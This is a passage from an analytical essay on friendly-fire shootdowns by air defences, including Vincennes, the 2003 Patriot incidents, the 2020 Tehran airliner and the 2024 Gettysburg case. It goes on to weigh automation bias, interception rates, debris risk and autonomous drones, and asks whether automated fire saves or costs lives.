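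Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, found that Rogers had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the regional commander, said Rogers really had less than a minute, because until then he was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun. His air-warfare adviser had asked to fire earlier, at 20 nautical miles, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no signals from a fighter's radar.

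The ship's computers correctly recorded the airliner climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending a civil identity code. But an operator had pointed his identity interrogator at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. A military aircraft on the ground probably replied with a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator attributed that code to the airliner, and others in the combat centre repeated that an F-14 was approaching.

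Several checks then failed to correct the mistake. The operator looked at the airline timetable, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. An officer called out that the track might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the track stayed labelled as an F-14. The crew sent four warnings on the international distress frequency and five on a military one that the airliner could not receive. None of the warnings made clear which aircraft they were meant for, and Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to monitor the distress channel.

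In the last half-minute or so, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The large screens in front of Rogers could not show height. The adviser had a small display directly in front of him that could, but he trusted the report and passed it on. Crist thought this error may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that, because the aircraft could still have attacked from its true height and Rogers had other reasons to suspect it. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

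It is harder to judge how far the revised rules were to blame. Fogarty listed the attack on Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. But the crew of USS Sides, a frigate in the same force about 18 miles away, saw that the aircraft was climbing and using a civil code, and her captain judged it no threat to his ship. His decision was easier because he had no gunboats to fight and the aircraft was not heading straight for him. American ships in the Gulf had also challenged aircraft 150 times in the previous month without shooting one down. The rules allowed Rogers to fire on the basis of what he had heard, but they do not explain why so much of it was false.

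Those 150 challenges may also have shaped what the crew expected. Of these, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so an aircraft that a ship challenged was very likely to be military.

Fogarty recommended no change to the rules and no punishment. He proposed that the large screens be able to show height, that the interrogator follow the selected track, and that warnings include the aircraft's code, position and course. He also suggested that crews train against target drones flying like airliners. Crist gave the adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the reports, but the Defense Secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice.

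Official accounts of the shooting have needed correction. Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving outside its normal corridor. *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, in the Los Angeles Times, showed that Fogarty's findings contradicted this. The published report also quotes the ship's radio warnings that it was in international waters, but Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters when it fired.

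### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Patriot batteries shot down two allied jets during the invasion of Iraq and killed three airmen. This time, the software made the first mistake.

On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it seemed to be diving at the battery. The battery's criteria for such missiles were broad enough to fit a descending aircraft. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The battery was working alone because much of its communications equipment had not arrived, and it received no reply from the jet identifying it as friendly. British investigators also found that the battery crew's training had covered generic threats rather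 than those in Iraq, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms.

Ten days later another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in his book *Army of None* (2018). The screen showed what looked like a ballistic missile heading for the battery, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" in case it was real. The officer meant only to prepare for a decision to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

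Between the two shootings, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar. According to the U.S. Army, nobody was hurt.

In both fatal cases, the crew saw the software's conclusion more clearly than the evidence for it. Patriot's control station displays the computer's classifications as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An officer who sees a missile icon needs another source, such as a radio link to the air base, to find out if it is wrong. In 2003 those sources were poor. According to SpaceNews, a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, found that identification systems worked badly and that Patriot's radar picture could not be combined with data from other sensors. The panel also thought that Patriot had too much autonomy and its operators too small a role in choosing targets.

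Crews were also badly prepared to question a missile alarm. The Army admitted in a briefing that for 12 years Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles. As a result, some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003).

The Pentagon had known about the identification problem before the war. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the panel called it "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it properly. In late 2004 the U.S. Army said changes to hardware, software and procedures had already improved Patriot.

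### Tehran, 2020

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at Iraqi bases used by American forces, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people aboard died. The crew were on alert for American retaliation and mistook the Boeing 737 for a cruise missile.

Iran's civil aviation investigators found that the crew had moved their Tor missile launcher without properly realigning it with north. Its bearings were wrong by 107 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. His procedures required permission to fire, but he launched without it and fired a second missile about half a minute later.

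An Iranian general said the operator had only ten seconds to decide. Even if that is true, the launcher had been misaligned before the airliner appeared, and officials had hours to close the airspace. A Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shooting, but blamed its authorities for leaving civilian aircraft in danger. An Iranian court later convicted ten members of the armed forces. Canada began Safer Skies, an international effort to improve warnings to airlines and encourage governments to close dangerous airspace sooner.

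### The Red Sea and Kuwait

The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 on 22 December 2024. The jet was one of several returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman, and the cruiser's crew mistook it for an incoming missile, according to The Washington Times (2025). Both of the jet's crew members survived. Gettysburg also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed. As in the imaginary harbour, friendly aircraft were returning to a force that expected missiles.

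The Navy uses the word "Bittersweet" on the radio to warn of possible friendly fire. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the investigation report, recounts that commanders realised what was happening too late to use it. The article also describes rushed training and failed equipment before the shooting. Janes reports that investigators also found the cruiser had too few opportunities to train with the rest of the carrier group. They concluded that most of the information available to the captain should have persuaded him not to fire.

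*U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (The Aviationist, 2025) reports that officials called the shooting preventable, even though the group had been under continuous threat from missiles and drones. The officials' finding is more critical than Fogarty's judgement of Rogers, who had faced similar pressure.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack, and that all six crew members had survived. Central Command did not give the firing mode or the orders in force in its announcement, and some press reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot rather than a missile battery. The incident shows that allies can still misidentify one another during a raid, but it is weak evidence about automated fire.

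### Which part failed?

The better documented cases combine several kinds of failure.

| Case | Software and equipment | Identification | Rules and orders | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Automatic tracking on one radar was broken | Crew knew it was an Iraqi jet but misjudged its intention | Allowed the crew to defend the ship | Warned too late and left the gun in stand-by |
| Vincennes | Radar data was correct, but the large screens did not show height | Operator attached another aircraft's code to the airliner | Allowed a shot on the reports the captain received | Reported a descent that nobody checked |
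| Patriot and the Tornado | Software took a jet for an anti-radiation missile | No friendly reply | Broad criteria for a battery working alone | Accepted the software's label |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | Software showed a false ballistic missile | Poor links to other sensors | Automatic fire at ballistic missiles | Made the launchers ready in automatic mode |
| Tehran | Launcher's bearings were wrong | Operator took an airliner for a cruise missile | Required permission to fire | Misaligned the launcher and fired without permission |
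| Gettysburg | Some equipment had failed | Crew took a returning jet for a missile | Not published | Had trained too little with the carrier group |

Only the F/A-18 over Iraq was clearly shot down by a system that fired without anyone approving that shot. People approved the shots at the Tornado and the Iranian airliner, so semi-automatic or manual control alone would not have saved them. The Patriot crew trusted a computer that was wrong, while the crew of Vincennes believed colleagues who contradicted their computer's correct information.

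These inquiries found fairly little fault with the rules themselves, and may have been too lenient. An admiral who finds the rules adequate protects the senior officials who approved them from blame. The Tornado inquiry is more convincing on this point because British investigators criticised both the rules and the battery's criteria.

Operators could probably have prevented most of these losses. The adviser on Vincennes could have checked one display, and the Iranian operator could have waited for an answer. The Patriot officer could have taken the system out of automatic mode before making the launchers ready. This is easier to see afterwards, when an investigator knows which of a dozen reports was false. The Tornado is the hardest case, because the Patriot crew had a minute to respond to what looked like a missile on the screen and had nobody to ask.

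### Can people supervise these systems?

The Patriot losses led the Army to study its crews as well as its equipment. The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked for an assessment of human performance, according to a report from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory, led the work and returned to the subject in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

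Hawley blamed engineers' habit of automating one function after another without asking whether the remaining tasks made a workable job for a person. He also blamed the Army's habit of trusting the system too readily and training crews in fixed drills, which taught them to follow its recommendations rather than judge them. Supervising a machine that is usually right is dull, and people do it badly over long periods. When something unusual happens, the operator has to understand it within seconds, after hours with little to do. Hawley therefore thought supervision needed more expertise than manual control, while armies tended to assume it needed less.

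Bode and Watts reached a similar conclusion about passive supervision in their study of air defences. They examined the shootdowns by Vincennes, the Patriot batteries and the Iranian Tor crew, along with the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 by a Buk missile over Ukraine in 2014. They also argued that decades of small design decisions had made a reduced human role seem normal before diplomats began to debate what human control should mean. This is plausible for Patriot but fits Vincennes less well, because her crew had plenty to do and ignored accurate data from the machine.

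Unlike accident reports, experiments can isolate automation bias. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote Directive 3000.09, and researcher Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

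In a survey of the public, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If crews behave the same way, a short introductory course could make them more trusting without improving their judgement. But unlike crews, the participants had not trained for months on one system and were not facing an approaching missile.

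Holbrook and colleagues (2024) made the task more stressful. Over 500 people in a simulated drone mission saw each target briefly and decided whether to attack it. An AI then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants changed their minds in most cases where it disagreed. Some deference was reasonable because they were uncertain about what they had seen, but they had no evidence that the AI could identify targets any better.

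In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed about 20 hours of instruction in using AI diagnosed cases with advice from a language model. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for those who received correct advice. The trial was small, and the doctors had far longer to think than an air defence crew has, but it suggests that general instruction in AI does not reliably protect experts from confidently stated errors.

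### Can training, displays and staffing restore control?

Many of the faults the inquiries found had ordinary remedies, and researchers have tested some of them. Critics of supervised automation, however, sometimes treat these failures as permanent limits of the human mind.

Better displays are among the best-supported remedies. After the Vincennes shooting, the US Navy funded a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built a display that set out the evidence for and against each explanation of a track, and tested it with experienced crews in simulated engagements. With the new display, crews identified more of the critical tracks early, spent less time asking one another for clarification, and took more defensive action against real threats. The results show that crews decide better when they can see the reasons for a label as well as the label, but not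 how often such a display would prevent a wrong shot in combat.

Training helps most when it includes some machine failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some students saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but some students in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis. The equivalent for a Patriot crew would be a drill in which the software sometimes labels a friendly jet as a missile. Patriot training before 2003 did little to prepare crews for such errors.

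Adding people is less reliable. In a flight-simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found that crews of two were no better than individuals at avoiding automation bias. In related work, they found that people made fewer such errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. The people in Vincennes' crowded combat centre were not independent of one another. Rogers had moved his best air-warfare officer into the adviser's seat and left a less experienced one in charge of the air-defence team. Crist thought this had removed a check on false reports. A second operator helps only if they have a separate source of information and are allowed to disagree.

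Organisations can also give crews a larger role from the start. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, contrast the Army's reliance on Patriot's automation with the Navy's practice of having Aegis crews shape and question their settings. They make a good case that organisation and training matter as well as software. However, Gettysburg was an Aegis ship, and Navy investigators found that its crew had trained too little with the carrier group. Sound supervision methods help little if ships deploy before their crews have practised them together.

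All these remedies work best when a crew has minutes rather than seconds to decide. Against a fast missile, better training helps mostly before an attack, when the crew chooses and tests the system's settings.

### Why the cases give no error rate

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that friendly fire made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements in 2003. That matches two allied jets among eleven targets; the other nine were Iraqi missiles that Patriot apparently shot down, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The 18 per cent is a share of Patriot's engagements, not the chance that it will shoot at a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties.

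Neither figure measures the chance that a crew will misjudge an aircraft on its screen. Some sorties passed several batteries and others passed none, and the Defense Science Board thought batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Nobody published a count of how often the software suggested a wrong target and an operator refused it.

Investigators seldom study cases where operators held fire as closely as they study deaths. On 8 June 1988, weeks before the loss of Flight 655, the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways airliner that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and almost hit another aircraft. Fogarty's report mentions the incident, which led to a formal protest from Dubai's air traffic controllers and an American apology. Other mistaken challenges may have gone unrecorded because the pilots answered and flew on.

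The same gap makes it impossible to compare automatic fire with human approval by counting famous disasters. A fair comparison would need the number of hostile and harmless tracks that crews faced in each mode, and the outcome of each track. Routine interceptions rarely leave a public record that detailed, and uneventful watches leave even less. If the Iraqi pilot had turned away on 17 May 1987, nobody would have held an inquiry into the empty seats in Stark's combat centre.

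## Does faster automated firing save lives or cost them?

Public records are too sparse to give a single answer, and the balance of lives saved and lost also depends on the target. Stopping an anti-ship missile can save a ship's crew, whereas even a correct shot at a person usually kills or wounds someone.

| Target | Likely benefit of faster automatic fire | Likely error | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
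| Missiles, rockets and shells | Large when a crew has only seconds | Software takes an aircraft for a missile, or debris falls on a town | Aircrew, passengers, people below |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Large in a mass raid, small on a quiet day | Harmless drone or light aircraft looks like an attack drone | Usually the drone's owner, sometimes a pilot or people below |
| Crewed aircraft | Often small, because crews tend to have minutes | Friendly jet or airliner looks hostile | Aircrew and passengers |
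| People | Fewer soldiers exposed at the front | Gun fires on a civilian, or on a soldier who is wounded or surrendering | The person in front of the gun |

Firing quickly mostly benefits the forces using the weapon, and they or their commanders choose its settings. Airliner passengers, who could be shot down by mistake, have no say in those settings.

### Do interceptions save lives?

Interceptors stop many missiles and rockets, although official success rates are less exact than they look. Israel claimed that Iron Dome stopped 85 per cent of the rockets it engaged in 2012 and 92 per cent of the rockets and mortar bombs it engaged in 2014, according to The Conversation's *As missiles fly, a look at Israel's Iron Dome interceptor*. These percentages exclude rockets that the batteries did not try to intercept.

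According to an Israeli military summary, militants in Gaza had fired 3,356 rockets by 4 August 2014. Of these, 475 misfired or came down inside Gaza, Iron Dome intercepted 578, 116 hit populated areas, and 2,187 landed elsewhere. Iron Dome therefore stopped 20 per cent of the rockets that reached Israel, but 83 per cent of those that threatened populated areas. A battery should ignore a rocket that is about to hit an empty field, so the lower figure isn't a sign of failure.

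Some critics doubted that the interceptions had worked. One American analyst put the success rate at 30 to 40 per cent, and another put it below 10 per cent. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, looked in videos for two explosions, one from the interceptor and one from the rocket's warhead, and rarely found the second. Bellingcat's *Don't Doubt the Iron Dome* (2016) replied that the two explosions are only a few thousandths of a second apart. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records one every 33 thousandths of a second, so it would usually fail to show the explosions separately. The lack of a visible second explosion is therefore weak evidence that an interception failed, though such videos can't prove that it succeeded either.

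Damage on the ground is a better test. Shelters protect people but not buildings, while interceptors protect both, so if only the shelters improve, injuries per rocket will fall but insurance claims for damaged buildings will not. Estimates that use this difference suggest that Iron Dome stopped less than 32 per cent of the dangerous rockets in 2012 and between 59 and 75 per cent in 2014. They also suggest that better sirens and shelters cut casualties in 2014 by more than half. These are correlations, and changes in the attackers' tactics could explain part of them, but they cast doubt on both the official rates and the harshest criticism.

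The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 was a harder test. Armstrong (2026), in *Michael Armstrong discusses how missile use has shaped the current war*, counts about 450 Iranian missile attacks on Israel in the first four weeks, with a reported interception rate of 92 per cent. An analyst quoted in The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles?* warned that Israel had released only fragments of its data. The released figures are at least consistent with each other, since the military acknowledged nine hits by single warheads and 30 cases of cluster warheads, which together make up about 9 per cent of the 450 attacks.

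The United Arab Emirates claimed an even better rate against missiles, 99 per cent by 10 March. The National (2026) reported that in the first week Emirati forces detected 205 ballistic missiles and destroyed 190, while 13 fell into the sea and two landed in the country. That is 93 per cent of the missiles, or 99 per cent excluding the 13 that fell into the sea. Fainberg and Fadlon note in their study of the Emirati defences that wartime conditions limited access to fuller data.

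Independent estimates of interception rates can be lower than official figures. After Iran's attack of April 2024, Israel said that it and its allies had stopped 99 per cent of more than 300 drones and missiles. Fetter and Wright (2025) used press stories, published reports and videos to estimate that Israel had stopped 80 to 85 per cent of the missiles it engaged. Israel's figure was higher partly because it included slow drones, which are easier to hit.

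Even at the lower rates, interceptors save many lives. Armstrong reports that Iranian missiles killed 20 people in Israel during the four weeks. If the defences stopped 92 per cent of the missiles, and the intercepted missiles would have been as deadly as those that got through, about 250 people would have died without interceptors. If the true rate was 80 per cent, about 100 would have died. Both estimates assume that people would have sheltered as well as they did.

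None of these figures measures how many lives depended on firing without a person's approval, and that number must be smaller. Suppose that requiring approval had reduced the Israeli defences' interceptions by 5 per cent. About 21 more missiles would have got through, killing roughly 12 more people. Automatic fire would then have saved lives overall only if its chance of destroying an airliner with 150 people aboard during those four weeks was less than about 1 in 13.

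The 5 per cent figure is invented and probably too high for long-range missiles, which take several minutes to reach Israel from Iran. Short-range rockets leave much less time. An Israeli military spokesman quoted in The Algemeiner's *Is Iron Dome a Failure?* said Iron Dome has 15 to 30 seconds to identify a launch, work out the rocket's path and plan the interception. People could not do those calculations by hand in that time, though they might have a few seconds to approve the result.

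### Would a machine hold fire more readily?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that autonomous weapons might eventually behave better than soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that a machine does not panic, take revenge or need to protect itself. Its designers can therefore make it wait when a target's identity is uncertain, even if the machine might be destroyed as a result. Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new information into what they already believe, and he cites the Vincennes as an example. He does not claim that existing weapons meet this standard, and he later supported a moratorium until they do.

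His argument about self-protection works well for an empty patrol boat. The earlier threshold for firing on a possible airliner was 75 per cent, with 50 sailors at risk. If only the boat is at risk, and its owner counts its loss as equal to one death, the threshold rises to 150/151, or more than 99 per cent.

But most air defences protect people. Even if a Patriot battery had no crew to lose, holding fire on what might be a missile could put the town behind it at risk. A navy could still send an uncrewed boat with a radar and camera well ahead of its ships to approach an unknown aircraft or vessel without endangering a crew.

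Automated systems also have the advantage of not tiring, which matters particularly on long watches like the one on which Stark's crew missed a jet turning towards them. This does not help when the software has the wrong information, as happened in the Patriot shootdowns, because the system will fire on a false missile track as readily as on a real one.

Arkin's proposed design may be more useful to air defenders than his comparison with soldiers. He describes an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed shot against a set of rules and blocks any that break them. Similar software on a ship could block launches at any track that is climbing along an airline route and sending a civil code. The computers on Vincennes had recorded all of this about Flight 655, so such a block might have saved the airliner.

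An attacker could exploit the block by imitating an airliner, so the captain would need a way to override it. A captain under stress might override it too quickly, but would first have to see why the computer objected, which Rogers never did. A system that automatically blocks doubtful shots could let some attackers through, but it would not launch missiles itself.

### What should a crew do with 20 saved seconds?

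When faster software saves seconds, people can use them to judge the target or to fire earlier. Suppose an upgrade alerts a ship's crew to an unidentified target 20 seconds earlier. One rule has them spend those seconds on a second identification check, which leaves time to fire only one interceptor if the target still looks hostile. Another has them fire at once, which leaves time to see whether the interceptor has hit and to fire another if it has missed.

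Assume that each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, independently of the other, and that an attacker who gets through kills 50 sailors. The second check clears 90 per cent of harmless targets but also wrongly clears 2 per cent of attackers.

If the target is an attacker, firing early saves an average of 8.8 lives. It gives two chances to hit, which leaves a 4 per cent risk that the attacker gets through, for an average of 2 deaths. With the second check, the risk is 21.6 per cent (2 per cent from a wrong clearance plus 19.6 per cent from a missed shot), for an average of 10.8 deaths.

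If the target is an airliner with 150 people aboard, firing early kills an average of 144, because the crew has a 96 per cent chance of hitting it. With the second check, the crew fires in only one case in ten and hits the airliner in 8 per cent of all cases, so the average falls to 12 deaths, a saving of 132 lives per false alarm.

If p is the chance that the alarm is real and C is the number of lives the check saves when it isn't, firing early gives fewer expected deaths when

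p × 8.8 > (1 − p) × C

| What the target might be instead | Deaths if the crew checks first | Deaths if it fires early | Chance of attack needed to justify firing early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner with 150 aboard | 12 | 144 | 94% |
| Friendly jet with 2 aboard | 0.16 | 1.92 | 17% |
| Drone whose debris would kill 0.1 people on average | 0.008 | 0.096 | 1% |

When attackers are rare, even a good detector's alarm may have only a 9 per cent chance of being real, as in the earlier example, so the crew should check anything that might have people aboard. During a heavy raid, when 99 per cent of alarms are real, the calculation favours firing early even at a possible airliner. This is worrying because the crew in Tehran was also confident that an attack was coming, and a crew that overestimates p will skip the check when it could save the most people. Like the earlier thresholds, these don't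 determine whether a shot is lawful.

Some crews could combine the two rules by launching at once and doing the second check while the interceptor is in flight. An interceptor travelling at 700 metres a second covers 14 kilometres in 20 seconds, so if the target is farther away than that, the crew could finish a 20-second check and, if the target failed it, destroy the interceptor before it arrived. This wouldn't work with a gun, and it depends on somebody pressing the destruct button in time. Launching first may also be unlawful if the crew could have completed the check beforehand, since Sari argues that attackers must verify the actual target.

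The rules of engagement should therefore state what the crew must do with the extra time. A crew afraid of being hit has a strong reason to use it for a second shot, even though the designer may have meant it as time to think. A simple rule would allow early automatic fire at tracks that only a missile could produce, and require the second check for everything else.

### Where does identification break down?

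Software identifies targets best in the conditions for which engineers designed and tested it. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they cannot interpret subtle clues to people's intentions. Bias in the algorithms could put some groups at greater risk. In Geneva in 2023, the State of Palestine warned that software might treat all men of military age as combatants, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*.

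These are good objections to a gun that fires at people, but they apply much less to one that fires only at missiles. A missile in flight has no intentions to interpret and cannot surrender. Designers still have to make sure that the object on the radar is a missile.

Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, also thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, over open ocean or in structured airspace, but not in close combat on the ground, where a figure in a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he describes a battle in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

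Ramos's story is an odd argument for human judgement, because his own judgement failed. He accepts this, and says that software that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he objects to letting the machine make the decision. His case supports using software as a second check, but it doesn't show whether people or machines make more mistakes in a street.

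Ramos is also too optimistic about the sky, which he calls low-clutter and predictable. That is true of the upper atmosphere during a ballistic missile attack, but less true near an airport or around an aircraft carrier when its jets are returning. Patriot crews and the crew of Gettysburg shot down friendly aircraft in skies that were simple compared with a crowded street.

The best reply to these objections is to allow automatic fire only at targets and in places for which the system has passed realistic tests. The limits have to be narrow enough to exclude unusual cases. At the imaginary harbour, a returning fighter whose codes had expired still met every criterion. Engineers could add that case to the tests afterwards, but there will be others that nobody has thought of.

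JURIST's article concludes that the safest option is always to keep an autonomous weapon under an operator's direct control. This is sensible for a gun that may have people in its line of fire, if the operator has time to look, but it could easily be the more dangerous choice for a ship with six seconds to stop a missile.

### Shared faults, falling debris and cheap shots

A software fault can be present in every copy of a system, whereas human crews make different mistakes. Suppose 20 batteries each meet one friendly aircraft with the same unusual flight path. If each crew independently has a 2 per cent chance of wrongly firing, the crews will fire on 0.4 aircraft on average. Suppose instead that the batteries fire automatically, and there is a 1 per cent chance that their shared software has a fault that makes it fire on every such aircraft. The average falls to 0.2, but there is a 1 per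 cent chance that the batteries fire on all 20 aircraft. The chance that 20 independent crews would all fire wrongly is practically zero.

A shared fault is also easier to correct everywhere. If the 20 flights happen on different days, headquarters can suspend automatic mode after the first mistake and spare the other 19. Engineers can later repair every copy, which is quicker than retraining 20 crews. Suspending automatic mode helps only if headquarters reacts in time. In 2003, Patriot's second fatal mistake came ten days after its first. During a raid, all 20 aircraft might be in the air at once. One precaution is to keep some batteries in semi-automatic mode, so that a single fault cannot make all of them fire.

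Even when a system identifies its target correctly, falling debris can hurt people on the ground. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) includes a photograph of debris from an Iranian missile intercepted over Doha. In Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, falling fragments seriously injured a seven-year-old girl, one of the few casualties that night. Published casualty counts rarely separate deaths caused by debris from deaths caused by warheads that got through, so the danger from debris is hard to measure.

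Debris from an interception usually does less damage than an intact warhead, so intercepting a missile aimed at a town is still worthwhile, but intercepting a rocket that will probably miss may not be. Suppose a rocket has a 2 per cent chance of hitting houses, where it would kill one person on average. If debris from an interception would cause an expected 0.03 deaths, compared with 0.02 from the rocket, the battery should let the rocket land. Firing sooner can reduce the danger from debris. If the incoming weapon travels at 300 metres a second, intercepting it 20 seconds earlier means the debris falls from a point 6 kilometres farther out, perhaps above the sea instead of the town.

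Crews may fire more often when a weapon is cheap to use, so mistakes can increase even if the error rate falls. Suppose a base shoots at 50 targets a year with expensive interceptors and makes a mistake in 2 per cent of cases, or once a year. It then buys an automatic gun that makes mistakes in only 0.5 per cent of cases, but shoots at 500 targets a year because the ammunition is cheap. The base now makes 2.5 mistakes a year.

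Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra 450 targets are. If many are attack drones that the base would once have had to ignore, the gun could save more people than it harms. The base would also use fewer expensive interceptors. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington research group, estimated that the Emirates and Kuwait may have used about 75 per cent of their Patriot stocks, and Bahrain 87 per cent. Commanders can get these benefits with fewer needless shots if they require the same evidence before firing even when shots get cheaper.

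### Could permission spread from missiles to people?

A government that allows automatic fire at missiles may later allow it at drones, then at vehicles, and eventually at soldiers, and each step can seem small. JURIST reports that in July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a counter-drone system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them. The same kind of gun can hit a person, so the main barriers to using it against people are its software and its operators' orders.

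Some officials want to take that step to protect their own soldiers. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, said in an interview reported in Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* that sensors, drones and machine guns on automated turrets could replace most frontline infantry. This is a serious humanitarian argument for a country short of soldiers, because a turret can hold a trench without any defenders dying in it. But an attacker who tries to surrender to the turret, or a villager who walks past it, depends on software to recognise what they are doing.

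Two reports from Ukraine suggest that autonomous weapons have already killed people, though neither involved a defence system. The first concerns a test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine, in about mid-2024. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) says that ten Ukrainian drones cut their communications, used onboard AI to search for Russian soldiers and attacked without human approval. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) puts the death toll at two or more.

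This account is poorly confirmed. It comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who may profit from a reputation for advanced weapons. Ukraine's government has not confirmed it, and officially its forces do not use systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. A drone that has cut its radio link may also leave no video or operator's log for an investigator to check.

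There is better evidence for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A small drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe the drone was autonomous. It was one of about six flying together without radio signals. The drones had cameras and small Nvidia computers, but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The fatal drone's computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see its images of the terrain and the code for the types of target it could recognise.

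Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, a computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. But the analysis of the code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. They showed the reporters wreckage from two drones, and the New York Times article does not show wreckage from the one that killed the three civilians.

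If the account is right, Russian operators chose the petrol station and the drone chose where to hit it, probably looking for propane tanks. The drone failed to fly round a building and exploded beside people. The deaths seem to have come from bad navigation, not from software mistaking civilians for soldiers. A pilot watching through the camera might have turned away in time. A drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same building. Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul* relays the view that AI guidance can be more precise than coordinates set before launch.

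Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for such deaths, because the operators "selected a target category, not a victim." International criminal law usually requires intent, and a commander may not have foreseen what an unobserved drone would do. But someone chose a petrol station in a city, and a court could examine that choice without having to attribute intent to the software. Accountability is harder to establish when operators choose only an area and a type of person, as Kokhanovskyy described.

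It is not clear that automatic air defence led to any of this. In Ukraine the main pressures seem to be the shortage of infantry and radio jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Those pressures would exist even without automatic air defence. Navies have also had automatic anti-missile guns since about 1980, and most have not used them to justify automatic fire at people.

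That history is somewhat reassuring, but ship guns were heavy, expensive and far from most civilians. A small turret that can defend a trench against drones already points at the ground where enemy soldiers will appear, and a software update could add them to its targets. A government that wants to limit automatic fire to drones should write "no automatic fire at people" into both the weapon's approval and its rules of engagement, and require a new decision by a named minister to change either. The turret's software should also stop the gun from firing when a person is in the line of fire, though attackers could then walk beside their drones for protection.

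## Can automated defences start or widen a war?

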